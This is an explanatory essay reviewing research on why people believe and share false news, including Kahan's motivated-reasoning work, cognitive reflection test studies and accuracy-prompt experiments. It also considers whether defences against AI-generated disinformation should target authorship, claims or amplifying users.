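# Why people share false content, and whether defences against AI-generated disinformation should target users or text

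## The question, the rival explanations and the three possible targets

Misinformation is false or misleading information, and much of it reaches people on social media because someone they follow shared it. Fabricated news existed long before social media. In 1835, the New York newspaper The Sun ran six invented articles about life on the moon. Research on why people believe and share such stories grew quickly after 2016, when invented political stories that looked like ordinary journalism circulated around the time of the US presidential election and the Brexit referendum.

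Psychologists still disagree about why people share false stories. Some hold that people do so mainly because they do not stop to ask whether the stories are true. Others hold that partisan loyalty and the wish for approval matter more, either by distorting what people believe or by making them willing to share what they doubt. Meanwhile, language models write fluent articles and posts very cheaply, and people who run influence campaigns already use them. A platform or government agency that wants to limit the damage must decide whether to look for machine-written text, false claims, or users who are likely to pass those claims on. Resolving the psychologists' dispute may not settle that choice, or even affect it much.

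### False content, believed and shared

Researchers use the word "misinformation" in two ways. In the narrower usage, which Perfors (2025) describes in *Information and Misinformation*, misinformation comes from someone who thinks it is true, and disinformation from someone who knows it is false. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) use the word more broadly in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association. They apply it to anything "demonstrably false or otherwise misleading", whatever its source or purpose, because motive is hard to prove without legal or historical documents. Under this definition, disinformation is misinformation that somebody spreads in order to deceive.

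The broader usage also suits the study of sharing, because people with different intentions can post the same text. If a propagandist knowingly invents a false story and a teacher reposts it unchanged in good faith, then under the narrower usage the first post is disinformation and the second is misinformation.

Deciding what counts as misleading is harder than the definitions suggest. Some researchers count links to outlets with poor reputations, while others use claims that fact-checkers have rejected. Both methods can miss much misleading content. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of a Chicago Tribune headline about a "healthy" doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The newspaper was reputable and the headline was technically accurate, but the headline implied that the vaccine had caused the death, and there was no evidence of that at the time. The story became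 the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021.

Believing a false story and sharing it are separate acts. In *Political Psychology in the Digital (mis)Information age*, Van Bavel, Harris and colleagues (2021) describe the connection as a set of paths. Seeing a false story can make a person believe it, and believing it can make the person share it. But seeing it can also lead directly to sharing, without belief playing a part. If much sharing happens this way, a correction that changes people's minds may still leave the story circulating.

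### Three explanations of the same click

One of the best-known false stories of 2016 claimed that Pope Francis had endorsed Donald Trump for president. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021), a Nature paper whose experiments started much of the later argument, distinguishes three reasons why a Trump supporter might share that story.

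On the confusion account, the supporter shares the story sincerely, believing that the Pope really did endorse Trump. They may not know how fake news sites work, may not know enough about the Vatican, or may let political bias affect how they weigh the story.

On the preference account, the supporter knows or suspects that the story is false but shares it anyway because something else matters more to them. They may want to help the party, show their views to friends, or stir up trouble, or they may think the story would be remarkable if true.

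On the inattention account, the supporter could have recognised the story as implausible and would then not have wanted to share it, but never considered whether it was accurate. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, blame the setting for this. People scroll quickly through news mixed with family photographs and cat videos, for which accuracy is irrelevant. Every post also carries a running count of likes, so the feed directs attention to how other people will react.

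The three cases look identical from outside. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* notes that without a measure of how credible people found a story, nobody can tell whether they believed it, failed to assess it, did not care that it was false, or shared it in order to disinform. The paper's default interpretation is that they believed the story or found it plausible enough.

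Asking people whether stories are accurate roughly separates confusion from preference and inattention. To separate preference from inattention, Pennycook and colleagues propose an accuracy prompt, a message or question that makes people think about accuracy before they share, without telling them which stories are false. People who had overlooked accuracy should then share fewer false stories, but people who knowingly share falsehoods should continue, since they learn nothing new from the prompt.

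This reasoning depends on Pennycook and Rand's assumption that preferences are stable over months or years and that a prompt changes only attention. If being asked about accuracy also makes people care more about it, or about looking careful in front of a researcher, then sharing could improve even though preference had been the problem. The explanations are also compatible, since one person may share three false stories for three different reasons. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much false sharing each explanation accounts for, and whether that differs between the average user and the most committed partisans.

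### Two meanings of "motivated reasoning"

The phrase "motivated reasoning" causes more trouble in this literature than any other, because writers attach it to two of the accounts.

In its stricter sense, motivated reasoning concerns belief. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, whose work on politics and reasoning opened the dispute, defines it in *Key Insight* as weighing evidence to serve some goal other than forming an accurate belief. He compares this with a simple Bayesian reader, who starts with some odds that a claim is true, judges how many times more likely a new piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and multiplies the odds by that number, the likelihood ratio.

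Suppose a voter puts the odds that a senator took a bribe at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A new report that is three times as likely to appear if the senator is guilty than if they are innocent should multiply those odds by three, to 3 to 4, or about 43%. A politically motivated reader instead chooses a multiplier that suits their side. It might be 10 if the senator belongs to the other party, which raises the probability to 71%, or 1 if the senator belongs to their own, which leaves it at 20%. Kahan distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which the multiplier depends on what the reader already believes about the senator rather than on party loyalty.

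The example also shows why motivated reasoning is hard to demonstrate. If two voters both use the correct multiplier of 3, but one starts from odds of 1 to 4 and the other from 4 to 1, they end up 43% and 92% confident, though neither has reasoned badly. Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, raise this objection to much of the earlier work: honest people who get their news from Fox and from MSNBC will hold different factual beliefs, and so will judge the same headline differently. Kahan believes that politically motivated reasoning is real, but he is just as strict about the evidence for it. People who keep their opinion after reading a counterargument may simply have had strong grounds for it, or may have heard the argument before.

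A proper test therefore has to change people's motives without changing their knowledge, as *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* argues, or use issues so new that nobody has a prior opinion.

"Motivated reasoning" is sometimes used loosely to include people who share stories they do not believe because doing so helps their side. Strictly, their reasoning has not gone wrong, since they may have judged the story correctly. To detect this behaviour, a researcher needs to know both whether a person believes a story and whether the same person would share it, and then look for stories the person would share despite judging them false. But asking about belief first also prompts people to think about accuracy, so the researcher observes only the knowing sharing that persists after that prompt.

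The two senses of "motivated reasoning" belong to different accounts. Politically biased belief is one cause of confusion, and Pennycook and colleagues list it as such, while knowingly sharing a useful falsehood belongs to the preference account. The two are easy to mix up. *Ideology, motivated reasoning, and cognitive reflection* (Kahan, 2013) describes people forming beliefs that signify loyalty to their group. This is a claim about what people come to think, though it sounds like a reason for posting something. *The role of political devotion in sharing partisan misinformation* (Pretus, Servin-Barthet and colleagues, 2023) uses a single motivational account to explain both belief and sharing, and opposes it to the view that people are lazy and not biased. That theory is reasonable, but evidence for one half of it is not evidence for the other. It is clearer to keep "motivated reasoning"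 for belief and "preference" for knowing sharing.

### Discernment and the bat-and-ball puzzle

Most of the experiments in this dispute report a measure called discernment. If people say they would share 30% of the true headlines they see and 20% of the false ones, their sharing discernment is 10 percentage points. Truth discernment is the percentage of true headlines that people rate as accurate minus the percentage of false headlines that they rate as accurate.

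Discernment is the difference between the shares of true and false headlines that people pass on, so it can stay the same even when they share fewer falsehoods. Suppose people share 30% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, which gives a discernment of 10 points. A measure that cuts those rates to 20% and 10% halves the sharing of false headlines but leaves discernment at 10 points. A measure that cuts only the rate for false headlines, to 15%, raises discernment to 15 points. A researcher can correctly report that gain as 5 points or as 50%.

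Discernment can also stay the same while partisanship has a large effect on belief. Suppose a reader accepts 70% of true headlines and 30% of false ones when they favour the reader's own party (concordant headlines), and 50% and 10% when they favour the other party (discordant headlines). The reader believes concordant headlines 20 points more often, but truth discernment is 40 points in both cases. Pennycook and Rand use discernment to measure whether people fall for fake news, and by that measure this reader's partisanship does no harm. Someone worried about the spread of partisan falsehoods could fairly object that the reader is three times as likely to believe a false headline when it favours their own party.

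The other recurring instrument is the cognitive reflection test (CRT), which Frederick (2005) introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. The answer is five cents. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Frederick noticed that people often wrote 10 cents and crossed it out beside the correct answer, but never the reverse. The original test has two more puzzles of this kind, about machines making widgets and lily pads covering a lake.

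The puzzles are meant to measure the habit of checking a first impression, but they also require some arithmetic, so a low score does not always indicate haste. The rival theories make opposite predictions about high scorers. If reflection corrects mistaken intuitions, high scorers should be better at telling true news from false, whichever party it favours. If people use reflection to defend their group, high scorers should be more polarised and better at persuading themselves that a falsehood that suits their group is true.

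### What a defender can look for

A defender who wants to use software against false content has three main things to identify.

Authorship detection tests whether an AI model wrote a text, regardless of its content. Claim checking assesses whether what a post says is false or misleading, whether a person or a model wrote it. Amplifier profiling uses people's past behaviour to identify which users are likely to spread false content. An amplifier is an account that spreads content mainly by resharing what others wrote, and it may belong to an ordinary person acting alone. Coordinated accounts are a separate matter because their deception lies in posing as independent people while acting together.

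These targets only partly overlap, since a language model can write an accurate flood warning and a person can invent a vaccine scare without software. When a sincere user reposts an AI-written falsehood, all three detectors have something to find, but the defender would act on the text's origin, its content or the person's account, depending on which detector was used.

Each also faces a difficulty in principle. For claim checking, Pennycook and Rand point out that professional fact-checkers often disagree about how to classify a story, and that the subject matter changes quickly, so software trained on election rumours was probably of little use when COVID-19 arrived. Profiling can be used without punishing anyone. *Most People Don't Actively Seek to Share Fake News*, a Scientific American article that presents the inattention account to general readers, suggests using advertisements to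 deliver accuracy prompts to groups at higher risk of sharing misinformation, such as older people or visitors to known misinformation sites. But the heaviest sharers may not resemble the people psychologists study, and Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they cannot tell whether such users appear in their surveys at all.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Any of these detectors will make errors, and four terms help describe them. The base rate is how common the target is. Recall is the share of real targets the detector catches. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent items it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, and is usually what a user whose post was wrongly flagged cares about.

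A detector with high recall and a low false-positive rate may still have low precision when its target is rare. The table shows how a hypothetical claim-checking program would perform on 100,000 posts.

| Base rate of false posts | Recall | False-positive rate | False posts caught | Other posts flagged by mistake | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 20% | 90% | 5% | 18,000 | 4,000 | 82% |
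| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 495 | 65% |

In the first row the program catches nine false posts in ten and still gets most of its flags wrong, because 5% of 99,000 innocent posts is a far larger number than 90% of 1,000 false ones. The second row has the same program working on a feed where falsehoods are common. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

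A defender can usually lower the false-positive rate by demanding stronger evidence before flagging anything, but then misses some real targets, which lowers recall. The right balance depends on what happens after a flag. An unnecessary accuracy prompt irritates a careful user for a few seconds, while suspending that user's account is a serious wrong.

Precision also depends on what counts as a correct flag. If an authorship detector flags 1,000 posts and an AI model wrote all of them, its precision is 100%. But if only 50 of those posts contain false claims, its precision is 5% for a defender trying to catch falsehoods.

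## Motivated reasoning and the cognitive reflection test, 2013 to 2019

### Why better reasoners might be more partisan

Kahan's idea of motivated reasoning builds on work by the psychologist Ziva Kunda in 1990. Kahan added an account of which political conclusions people want to reach, and why.

Kahan observes that most people gain nothing from being right about climate change or gun control. One person's vote or shopping has no noticeable effect on the climate, so a mistaken belief about it does that person almost no harm. But a belief that friends and colleagues regard as disloyal can do them a great deal of harm, because people they depend on may think them stupid or untrustworthy. Kahan therefore expects people to unconsciously resist evidence against positions that have come to mark membership of their group, a tendency called identity-protective cognition. This makes sense for each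 individual, but if everyone in a country does it, they will struggle to agree on facts.

Kahan expects high scorers on reasoning tests to be more polarised than low scorers because, if fitting beliefs to a group is useful, people who reason well should be better at it. People who think little about politics can follow friends and party leaders, but careful reasoners can also rebut counterarguments, work out which side of a technical question suits the group, and notice when obscure evidence threatens it.

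*The Partisan Brain*, a 2018 review by Van Bavel and Pereira, puts Kahan's idea into a broader model. In this model, a belief can serve several goals, including accuracy, belonging, status and moral values, and people adopt the belief that suits their party when the other goals together outweigh accuracy. Van Bavel and Pereira apply the model to memory and perception as well as reasoning. They cite a survey in which Trump supporters were more likely than Clinton supporters or non-voters to identify a photograph of the crowd at Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration as one of Trump's in 2017. Some of those respondents may have known the right answer but given the one that favoured Trump. Van Bavel and Pereira acknowledge that partisan errors of memory might likewise arise only when people report what they remember.

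Kahan and three colleagues asked people to work out from crime figures whether banning handguns had reduced crime. People with strong mathematical skills could solve the same problem when it had no political content. When it concerned guns, liberals did well if the figures showed that the ban worked, and conservatives did well if they showed the opposite.

### Prior beliefs can look like motives

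Kahan's 2013 experiment used the cognitive reflection test as the disputed evidence. The polling firm YouGov recruited 1,750 American adults to match the national population. They attempted the test's three puzzles, and only 13% solved the one about the bat and ball. The participants then rated, on a six-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the test was good evidence of how reflective and open-minded a person is.

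Kahan told all participants before they answered that psychologists believed the test measured these qualities. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that people who accept climate change had scored higher than sceptics in a recent study, and a third read that sceptics had scored higher. In the first group, left-leaning and right-leaning participants both gave the test an average rating of 3.0. Among those told that believers in climate change had scored higher, the left rated it 3.5 and the right 2.4. Among those told that sceptics had scored higher, the left rated it 2.6 and the right 3.1. The two sides shifted by about the same amount, which counts against the theory that conservatives are especially prone to motivated reasoning.

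The evidence that reflection makes this worse was weaker. Among people who read that sceptics scored higher, the partisan gap in the probability of calling the test valid was 28 percentage points wider for those with two correct answers than for those with none (margin of error 19 points). Among people who read that believers scored higher, the difference was 8 points (margin of error 11), so it may have been zero. Kahan suggests that low scorers misunderstood the less familiar claim that believers are closed-minded because the wording was dense, which is plausible, though he had not predicted it.

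Tappin, Pennycook and Rand raise a more basic objection in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*. They argue that the field's standard experiments often cannot support the causal conclusions researchers draw from them, because political motivation is again hard to separate from prior belief. A result that disappoints one party also contradicts what its members already think.

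People could disagree about the CRT's validity much as Kahan's participants did, even if they didn't care whether believers in climate change or sceptics scored higher. Suppose a liberal is 90% sure that believers are more open-minded than sceptics, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the CRT is valid. Assume that a valid test would always rank the more open-minded group higher, and that a worthless one would be equally likely to rank either group higher. The liberal would then expect sceptics to score higher with a probability of 10% if the test is valid and 50% if it is worthless. Learning that sceptics did score higher would therefore lower the liberal's probability that the test is valid from 50% to 17%. Learning that believers scored higher would raise it to 64%. A conservative with the opposite expectations would make the opposite adjustments.

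The same reasoning could explain why high scorers were further apart. Judging a test's quality from its result takes an extra step, which careful people are more likely to take. Similarly, in the handgun problem, a numerate person who expects bans to work may recheck the figures only if they seem at first to show that bans don't work.

Kahan could reply that the liberal's 90% confidence itself came from years of motivated reasoning. That may be true, but an experiment lasting a few minutes can't establish it. His data show that partisans judge the same evidence differently, but not whether they do so out of loyalty or because they started with different beliefs.

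### Reflection and fabricated headlines

Pennycook and Rand tested the prediction about good reasoners on fabricated news in *Lazy, not biased* (2019). They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In January 2017, 802 Americans each saw 15 true and 15 false headlines formatted as Facebook posts. The false ones came from the fact-checking site Snopes. A third of the headlines favoured Democrats, a third favoured Republicans, and the rest were not political. One false story described a drunken Hillary Clinton getting physical with two of her aides on election night. Participants rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale and later took a seven-question version of the CRT, with four questions that needed no arithmetic. That summer, 2,644 more people rated 12 true and 12 false political headlines.

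Pennycook and Rand reasoned that, if Kahan's theory was right, high CRT scorers would be more likely to believe false headlines that favoured their own side. The table shows how CRT score correlated with truth discernment and with how accurate people thought the false headlines were.

| Group | Belief in concordant false headlines | Belief in discordant false headlines | Truth discernment, concordant | Truth discernment, discordant |
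|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton supporters, January 2017 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Trump supporters, January 2017 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Clinton supporters, summer 2017 | −0.20 | −0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Trump supporters, summer 2017 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The correlations with belief are all negative, and all but the −0.08 are distinguishable from zero. People who did well on the puzzles were less likely to believe false stories, including stories that favoured their own side. The relationship is modest, since a correlation of −0.20 means CRT scores account for about 4% of the variation in belief.

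A separate group had rated how likely each political headline was to be true. The less plausible this group found a headline, the more strongly a high CRT score went with disbelief in it, and the correlation across headlines was about 0.8 for supporters of either candidate. Reflective people seem to have judged stories by how plausible they sounded. Pennycook and Rand suggest that their results differ from Kahan's because anyone who stops to think can see that an outlandish story is doubtful, whereas assessing climate science takes training that laypeople lack.

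These results rule out a strong version of Kahan's theory, in which reflection makes people more gullible about their own side's falsehoods. They are weaker evidence against the version Kahan tested, which concerns the gap between the parties. For example, unreflective partisans might believe 50% of concordant false headlines and 40% of discordant ones, while reflective partisans believe 35% and 20%. The reflective group would be less gullible about both kinds, but its partisan gap would be 15 points instead of 10.

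An appendix to the paper contains a hint of this. Pennycook and Rand estimated how the link between CRT score and perceived accuracy changed as headlines went from most favourable to Democrats to most favourable to Republicans. Among Trump supporters the coefficient rose from −0.21 to 0.06, so reflection was associated with slightly more favourable treatment of headlines that suited their side. Among Clinton supporters the shift also favoured their own side, but it was smaller and not statistically significant. The plausibility of a headline had a much larger effect on the coefficient than its partisan slant did, about four times as large for Trump supporters and nine times as large for Clinton supporters.

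Partisans also rated false headlines that suited their party as more accurate than those that suited the other. Pennycook and Rand suggest that different prior beliefs about what is plausible may explain this. But they did not measure those beliefs, and Tappin and colleagues' objection to Kahan's work applies here too. If loyalty and prior belief produce the same ratings, the ratings cannot show that loyalty played no part. In *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, the psychologist Bertram Gawronski makes a related complaint about the pair's later review of the field. He accepts that a lack of reflection makes people more susceptible to false news, but argues that Pennycook and Rand dismiss partisan bias only because they conceive of it wrongly.

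Pennycook and Rand report another limitation, which Kahan suggested. Asking people directly whether a headline is accurate may make them more analytic and objective than usual, in which case the survey would reduce the partisanship it is meant to measure.

### Judging a headline in seven seconds

People who score well on the CRT differ from others in many ways, so a correlation cannot show that thinking improves their judgement. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, therefore varied how much thinking people could do. In the main experiment, 1,012 people recruited through Mechanical Turk judged whether each of 16 political headlines described a real event accurately. Some took as long as they liked. The rest had to answer within seven seconds, the average time people needed just to read a headline, while remembering a pattern of five dots in a grid. They then saw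 the same headline again and could change their answer with no time limit.

People believed more false headlines when they answered in a hurry than after they had time to think, whether or not the headlines favoured their own party. Their belief in true headlines hardly changed. They were also more likely to believe headlines that favoured their party than ones that favoured the other, but this preference was equally strong before and after they had time to think. The estimated change in the preference was 0.004 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from −0.16 to 0.17.

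This experiment is better evidence than the CRT correlations because the experimenters controlled how long participants had to answer and how distracted they were. It counts against the idea that people use deliberation to convince themselves of falsehoods that favour their party. Partisan motives may still play a role, since the bias was already present in the seven-second answers. Either a quick, unreflective form of motivated reasoning or different prior beliefs would produce that result. Bago and colleagues note that other theories of motivated reasoning may predict different effects of deliberation than Kahan's does.

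*Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports another experiment in which people in a hurry became worse at telling true headlines from false ones, though they were no more inclined overall to call headlines true.

### From puzzle scores to sharing

The evidence so far concerns belief, whereas the inattention account is about people who share a story without considering whether it is true. People who are asked in a survey to judge a headline's accuracy have to consider whether it is true. If they still get it wrong, they are confused, possibly because they did not think hard enough. "Lazy" thinking in Pennycook and Rand's sense is therefore a cause of confusion, and a study can confirm that it matters without showing that inattention leads people to share false stories.

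*Lazy, not biased* includes a measure of sharing, and the results complicate a simple reading of its title. Participants who were open to sharing political content said whether they would consider posting each headline. High CRT scorers were less willing to share political headlines, whether false (correlations between −0.14 and −0.26) or true (between −0.11 and −0.26). As a result, CRT score had little connection with sharing discernment, the tendency to share true headlines over false ones. Of the eight correlations between CRT score and discernment for political headlines, only two were distinguishable from zero, both for Clinton supporters and headlines that favoured Democrats, and neither exceeded 0.11.

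The order of the questions may have hidden a real difference. Participants rated each headline's accuracy just before saying whether they would share it, so even the least reflective had accuracy in mind.

Measuring behaviour on social media avoids this problem. Mosleh, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*, gave the CRT to 1,901 Twitter users in June 2018 and collected public data from their accounts. The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and the largest group lived in the United Kingdom. The researchers looked for links to 60 news sites that professional fact-checkers had already rated for trustworthiness, and found them in 11,295 tweets from 728 users.

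High scorers tended to link to more trustworthy sites. They were more likely to retweet links to the BBC, which the fact-checkers trusted, and less likely to retweet links to the Daily Mail, which the fact-checkers did not trust. The association with CRT score was small (coefficient 0.078). Political conservatism had a negative association more than twice as large (−0.177). High scorers were also more likely to have posted a link to any of the news sites, which is hard to reconcile with their reluctance to share even true headlines in the surveys. They followed fewer accounts and tweeted more about politics and less about prize draws and giveaways.

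Mosleh and colleagues show some correlation between puzzle scores and what people post when no researcher is asking about accuracy. But they measure quality by the website's reputation, so a false story in a trusted newspaper would count in the user's favour. The correlation also has several possible causes. High scorers may pause before posting, as the inattention account would suggest. They may also know more about which newspapers are reliable, follow people who link to better ones, or want to look well informed. Controlling for age, education, income and politics does not rule out these explanations.

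The arithmetic in the CRT makes the results more ambiguous, because a high score may reflect ability as well as willingness to think. Pennycook and Rand concede that it remains to be seen whether the willingness is what helps people recognise false news. The distinction matters for any remedy because a reminder to think can only help people who already have the ability. Researchers needed experiments with accuracy prompts to find out whether inattention causes sharing.

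### Who is susceptible, according to 31 experiments

*Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the original responses from 31 US experiments, in which 11,561 people made 256,337 judgements about whether headlines were true. It excluded decisions about sharing. The analysis measured truth discernment, the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, separately from response bias, a general tendency to call headlines true or to call them false. On average, participants judged 68% of headlines correctly and showed no bias towards either answer.

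The results gave both sides of the dispute some support. People with high CRT scores were considerably better at telling true headlines from false ones (estimated effect 0.66, 95% interval 0.52 to 0.81), and somewhat more inclined to call any headline false. Partisanship affected response bias, in that people were readier to call a headline true when it suited their party, whether or not it was true (effect 0.29, interval 0.22 to 0.37). It had no clear effect on the ability to tell true from false, so a study that measured only discernment would have missed its influence. Because the two estimates describe different things, their relative size does not show that reflection matters twice as much as party.

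Sultan and colleagues also found the effect that Kahan had predicted. People with high CRT scores favoured their own side's headlines more strongly than people with low scores did, with an estimate of 0.16 and an interval from 0.09 to 0.24. This resembles the hint in Pennycook and Rand's appendix and the imaginary reflective partisans above, who believe fewer falsehoods overall but are more uneven about which ones. Sultan and colleagues advise caution because the effect is modest and some large studies with representative samples have failed to find it. Pooling the data also doesn't solve the problem of prior beliefs. Headlines that suit a person's party are more likely to be familiar, and in the six experiments that measured familiarity, people were much more willing to believe headlines they recognised. The apparent preference for one's own side could therefore be partly an effect of familiarity.

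*Susceptibility to digital health misinformation*, a narrative review, concludes that myside bias predicts susceptibility more strongly than numeracy or cognitive reflection does. Myside bias is the tendency to evaluate information in ways that confirm what one already believes, so it includes the effects of prior belief that Kahan's critics want to separate from party loyalty. The finding is a reason to doubt that reflection is the main influence on belief, but it is not evidence that people distort facts out of loyalty to their party.

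The participants may also have been better than the general public at telling true headlines from false ones. *Lazy, not biased* and the experiment with the seven-second limit recruited people through Mechanical Turk, who were markedly better at this than people recruited through Lucid, another survey platform. Most of the experiments showed true and false headlines in equal numbers, unlike real feeds.

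Evidence about what people believe cannot settle why they share false content, and the findings on age show this most clearly. In the pooled data, older adults were better than younger ones at telling true headlines from false, and more inclined to call headlines false. Yet Sultan and colleagues cite earlier research in which older adults visited more low-quality news sites and shared more misinformation. The older people who join online studies may be unusually comfortable with the internet, which could explain part of the contrast. If the rest of the contrast is real, many people in the age group that shares the most false news could have recognised it as false.

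## The inattention account and the accuracy prompt, 2020 to 2021

### Believing a headline and being willing to share it

The inattention account predicts that people will share stories they would call false if asked. Pennycook and colleagues tested this in August 2019, in the first of seven studies in their Nature paper. They recruited about 1,000 Americans through Mechanical Turk who had said they would consider sharing political content, and showed each person 18 true and 18 false headlines. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans. One randomly chosen group judged whether the headlines were accurate, and the other said whether they would consider sharing them.

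People in the accuracy group rated true headlines as accurate 55.9 percentage points more often than false ones, while whether a headline matched their politics made a difference of only 10.1 points. In the sharing group, political match mattered more than truth. People were 19.3 points more willing to share headlines that matched their politics than ones that didn't, and only 5.9 points more willing to share true headlines than false ones. The percentages below follow from the regression that Pennycook and colleagues published with the paper.

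| Headline | Rated accurate | Would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| True, concordant | 79% | 47% |
| True, discordant | 64% | 24% |
| False, concordant | 18% | 37% |
| False, discordant | 13% | 22% |

People were twice as likely to consider sharing a false headline that favoured their party as to believe one. One such headline claimed that police had arrested over 500 "migrant caravaners" with suicide vests. 15.7% of Republicans rated it as accurate, but 51.1% said they would consider sharing it. People were also more willing to share false headlines that favoured the other party than to believe them (last row of the table). Party loyalty can't easily explain that, although some people may have wanted to mock the story or complain about it.

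These results count against the confusion account as a full explanation, but they fit the preference account well: perhaps people know that the caravan story is doubtful and would post it anyway. Pennycook and colleagues offer two survey results against the preference account. When they asked people how important it was to share only accurate news, the most common answer was "extremely important". In a separate survey, 401 people rated accuracy as more important to their sharing decisions than whether content was surprising, interesting, funny or in line with their politics. These answers are weak evidence, since few people would tell a researcher that they don't mind spreading falsehoods.

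The comparison between the two groups is also flawed because their questions were worded differently. The accuracy group answered "to the best of your knowledge" whether a "claim" was accurate, while the sharing group said whether they "would consider" sharing a "story". The second question sounds more casual, and people might consider many things they would never do. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, tried both wordings with both questions in three experiments, two in Germany and one in Britain, with 1,656 participants in all. The wording had no detectable effect on accuracy judgements, but when people were asked about sharing, they distinguished true from false better if the question appealed to their knowledge. Even then, they did worse than people judging accuracy, so the wording explains only part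 of the gap. Bell and Buchner think the result supports the inattention account, because a few words about knowledge were enough to change what people said they would share.

### The same gap without party politics

If partisanship distracts people from accuracy, the gap should shrink for stories that have little to do with party. The start of the pandemic made it possible to test this. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments from mid-March 2020 that used 15 true and 15 false headlines about the virus. One false claim circulating at the time was that coconut oil kills the virus. Democrats and Republicans in the sample did not differ in how likely they were to believe the headlines. Lives were also at stake, which one might expect to make people careful about accuracy.

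In the first experiment, 853 people recruited through Lucid either judged the headlines' accuracy or said whether they would consider sharing them. Answers to true and false headlines differed by 0.66 standard deviations for accuracy and 0.12 for sharing. About a third more people were willing to share the false headlines than believed them. The researchers conclude that something more general than partisanship, such as the design of social media feeds, draws attention away from accuracy. But the result does not rule out the preference account, because someone might knowingly pass on a doubtful cure that is interesting, or that might help and seems unlikely to do harm.

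### How someone who values accuracy can share a falsehood

Pennycook and colleagues set out their theory as a mathematical model, which makes it easier to see what an experiment with accuracy prompts can show. The model assigns a utility to sharing a piece of content, meaning how much a person expects to like the result. In the supplement to the Nature paper, the utility of sharing content x is

U(x) = −a₁β₁F(x) + a₂β₂C₂(x) + … + aₖβₖCₖ(x)

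F(x) is how false the content seems to the person, from 0 for completely true to 1 for completely false. The C terms are the content's other qualities, such as how well it suits the person's politics or how funny it is. The βs are the person's preferences, with β₁ being how much they dislike sharing false content and the others how much they value the other qualities. Each a is 1 if the person is attending to that quality, which then enters the decision at its full weight. Otherwise a is 0, and the quality has no influence on the decision, however much the person cares about it.

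In an ordinary economic model every a equals 1, because people weigh everything they care about. Pennycook and colleagues assume instead that people can consider only some of the terms at once. The version they apply to their experiments has three qualities (accuracy, politics and humour), and people consider two of them in each decision. In the simplest form of the model, a person shares content if its utility is above zero.

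Suppose a woman gives accuracy a weight of 10, politics 7 and humour 4. She sees a headline that she would recognise as completely false if she thought about it. It suits her politics perfectly (a score of 1) and is moderately funny (0.5).

| What she considers | Utility of sharing | Does she share it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and politics | −10 + 7 = −3 | No |
| Accuracy and humour | −10 + 2 = −8 | No |
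| Politics and humour | 7 + 2 = 9 | Yes |

She cares most about accuracy, and if she could weigh all three qualities she would not share the headline, since −10 + 7 + 2 = −1. But she shares it whenever accuracy is the one she leaves out. If she considers accuracy 40% of the time, she will share headlines like this one 60% of the time. A prompt that gets her to consider accuracy 50% of the time will cut her sharing to 50%, without changing her values or telling her anything about the headline.

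A man with the same tastes who gives accuracy a weight of only 1 would share the headline in all three cases, so the prompt would have no effect on him. Pennycook and colleagues therefore treat a successful prompt as evidence against the preference account.

The model also allows for people between these extremes. Suppose another man gives accuracy a weight of 5, between politics at 7 and humour at 2. He shares the headline when he considers accuracy and politics (−5 + 7 = 2), but not when he considers accuracy and humour (−5 + 2 = −3). If those two combinations are equally common, raising his attention to accuracy from 40% to 50% cuts his sharing from 80% to 75%. He values politics more than accuracy, as the preference account holds, yet the prompt still reduces his sharing. A successful prompt therefore shows that people care about accuracy to some extent, but the researchers have to estimate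 the weights to establish that people care about it more than about politics.

### Asking about a single headline

Pennycook and colleagues tested the prompt in three survey experiments between 2017 and 2019. People in the treatment group first rated the accuracy of one non-political headline. The researchers told them this was a pretest for future studies, so they would not connect it with the main task. Everyone then saw 20 or 24 political headlines, half of them false, and rated how likely they were to share each on Facebook, on a six-point scale from extremely unlikely to extremely likely.

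Two of the experiments used Mechanical Turk and compared the prompt with no prompt. The third used a sample from Lucid, chosen to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and region, and included two more groups. One group rated how funny a headline was, to test whether answering any question made people more careful. The other group said whether they agreed that it was important to share only accurate and unbiased news.

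The table converts the six-point scale to a 0-to-100 scale and covers participants who said they would ever share political content. Discernment here is a difference between average scores, not between percentages.

| Experiment | Participants | Change for false headlines | Change for true headlines | Discernment without the prompt | Discernment with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, October 2017 | 727 | −5.5 | −0.2 | 5.4 | 10.7 |
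| Mechanical Turk, November 2017 | 780 | −5.8 | +0.7 | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Lucid, spring 2019 | 671 | −8.2 | −2.7 | 1.6 | 7.1 |

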